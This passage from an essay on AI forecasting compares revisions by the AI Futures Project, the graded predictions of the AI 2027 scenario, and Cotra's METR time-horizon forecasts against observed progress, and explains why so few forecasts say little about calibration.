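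The cause is hard to identify from one model. The old growth rate may have been too low, or GPT-6 Astra may be a one-time jump, since it did especially well on tasks that need many sequential reasoning steps. It also solved nearly all of the test tasks, so the estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour.

### The AI Futures Project's April revision

Forecasters' revisions show which of their earlier numbers they no longer believe, even before an AI system reaches the milestone and the forecast can be graded. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised both the growth rate and the threshold. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

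Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes log2(3), or 1.58, doublings. At 4 months each, that brings the date forward by 6.3 months. To compare this with the change in the doubling time, suppose the best 80% horizon was 2.7 hours in February 2026, a little under a quarter of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. With steady growth, the waits would be:

| Doubling time | Threshold of three work-years | Threshold of one work-year |
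|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 61 months | 52 months |
| 4 months | 44 months | 38 months |

The shorter doubling time and the lower threshold together move the forecast date 23 months earlier. The doubling time accounts for 14 to 17 of those months and the threshold for the other 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because his model allows successive doublings to get shorter. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, the final 1.58 doublings before a three-year horizon would take about 3 months instead of 6.

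Measurements supported the new growth rate, as METR's enlarged suite showed faster growth than the old one and the latest models had stayed on the fast trend. The evidence for the new threshold was much weaker. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain it by "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which shows that AI had improved but doesn't directly show how much more improvement an Automated Coder needs.

Cotra gives a better argument for a low threshold. Most large software projects consist of smaller pieces that different people can do, so AI systems that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving. Lowering the threshold from a work-year to 80 hours would bring the date forward by 19 months at a 4-month doubling time. Cotra doubts that splitting up projects would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.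 Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested addressing this problem directly by measuring how long a project would take a large team instead of one person.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario contains enough dated numbers to be graded before its main events are due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario predicted. In February 2026, they estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's. By July, a preliminary update had raised that estimate to about 75%.

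The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. If the world moves at p times the scenario's pace, where p is the pace multiplier, an event M months into the scenario happens after M/p months.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
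| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |

As with any rate error, the delay is longer for more distant events. At the 65% pace, the first event comes 11 months late and the second about 18 months late. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment the 65% pace gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The pace can also change. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the world had covered about six months of the scenario by the end of 2025, nine months after publication. Another 15 months of the scenario remained before coding was fully automated. Those would take 23 months at the same pace. If progress returned to the scenario's speed, they would take 15, and coding would be fully automated in April 2027.

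Individual predictions differed widely from this average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI's uplift to software research was about nine months behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated it at the start. Treating this error in the starting level as a slower pace of progress makes later dates look further off than they should.

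The averaging method also changes the forecast date. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gives 58% to 66%. The median of the individual predictions is 84%. Full automation of coding would come in April 2028 at 58% and in May 2027 at 84%.

The forecast for time horizons is hard to identify because the project's April 2025 model and the graph it originally published differed. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph, which contained an error and was steeper. It seems fair to judge the scenario against the steeper curve, because readers saw that one, but the central path is the right comparison for judging the model. The choice of curve moves the forecast date for full automation of coding by almost a year.

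Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario is also only weak evidence against the forecasters' own beliefs. Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Actual progress should usually be slower than that.

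The scenario's predictions about real work were less accurate. Naam calculated a 111-fold gap for OpenAI, which amounts to about two years if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months.

### The November revision

After moving its dates later in December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for Automated Coder earlier during 2026:

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
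| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

As of November, Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

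The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI has raised the pace of progress there from about 1.2 times to twice its old speed, a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive August forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

An event to which a model gave a 4% chance should lower confidence in the model, though it doesn't prove the model wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model and thought an acceleration this large had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the acceleration, the forecaster should be only about 47% sure of the model. The 1.7 figure is uncertain, however. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be a factor of about 1.2, leaving much less acceleration to explain.

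One of the new forecasts keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, which makes the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher February 2027. This method is doubtful because the model had not predicted METR's estimate well, and the few simulated futures that match it are the ones with the most extreme inputs. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028, partly because most of them assume no further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

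The forecasters moved the date earlier three times in a row, which could mean that they had been reacting too slowly. If they used all their evidence well, nobody could predict the direction of the next revision. But even then, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and the December 2025 revision moved the date later. The November forecast may also turn out to be an overreaction, but nobody will know before the end of 2027.

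### How much a few forecasts can prove

The forecasts that allow a rough comparison with events, or with a trend that still has to continue, missed in both directions:

| Forecast | Main source of error | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, revenue in 2025 | level | too slow | 4–5 months |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario | rate | too fast | 3–6 months |
| *AI 2027*, start of 2027 events | rate | too fast | 7–11 months |
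| Cotra, January 2026 | rate | too slow | 4–5 months |
| Cotra, March 2026 | level | too fast | 3–4 months |
| Horizon without written reasoning | unclear | too slow | 2 years or more |

These six tests are far from independent. Three of them, and one part of the *AI 2027* grade, concern METR's time horizon over the same year and a half. Horizons grew faster than their long-run trend throughout that period, which was enough to make any forecast based on that trend too slow. If growth had slowed to a 7-month doubling time in early 2026, Cotra's January median would have been too fast. The people who made several of the forecasts also graded them, and forecasters who publish their misses may be more careful than those who don't.

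So few forecasts would reveal little about a forecaster's calibration even if they were independent. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and an overconfident forecaster's contain it only 60% of the time. With five forecasts each, the well-calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of missing at least twice, and the overconfident one has a 34% chance of missing at most once. It takes dozens of forecasts to tell them apart.

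Most of these forecasts also looked little more than a year ahead. Cotra's January forecast covered just over two doublings, and her doubling time was about 1.2 months too long. Over ten doublings, the same error would make the forecast date about a year too late. Nobody can yet check a forecast that long made from METR's data, because METR published its first time horizons only in March 2025.
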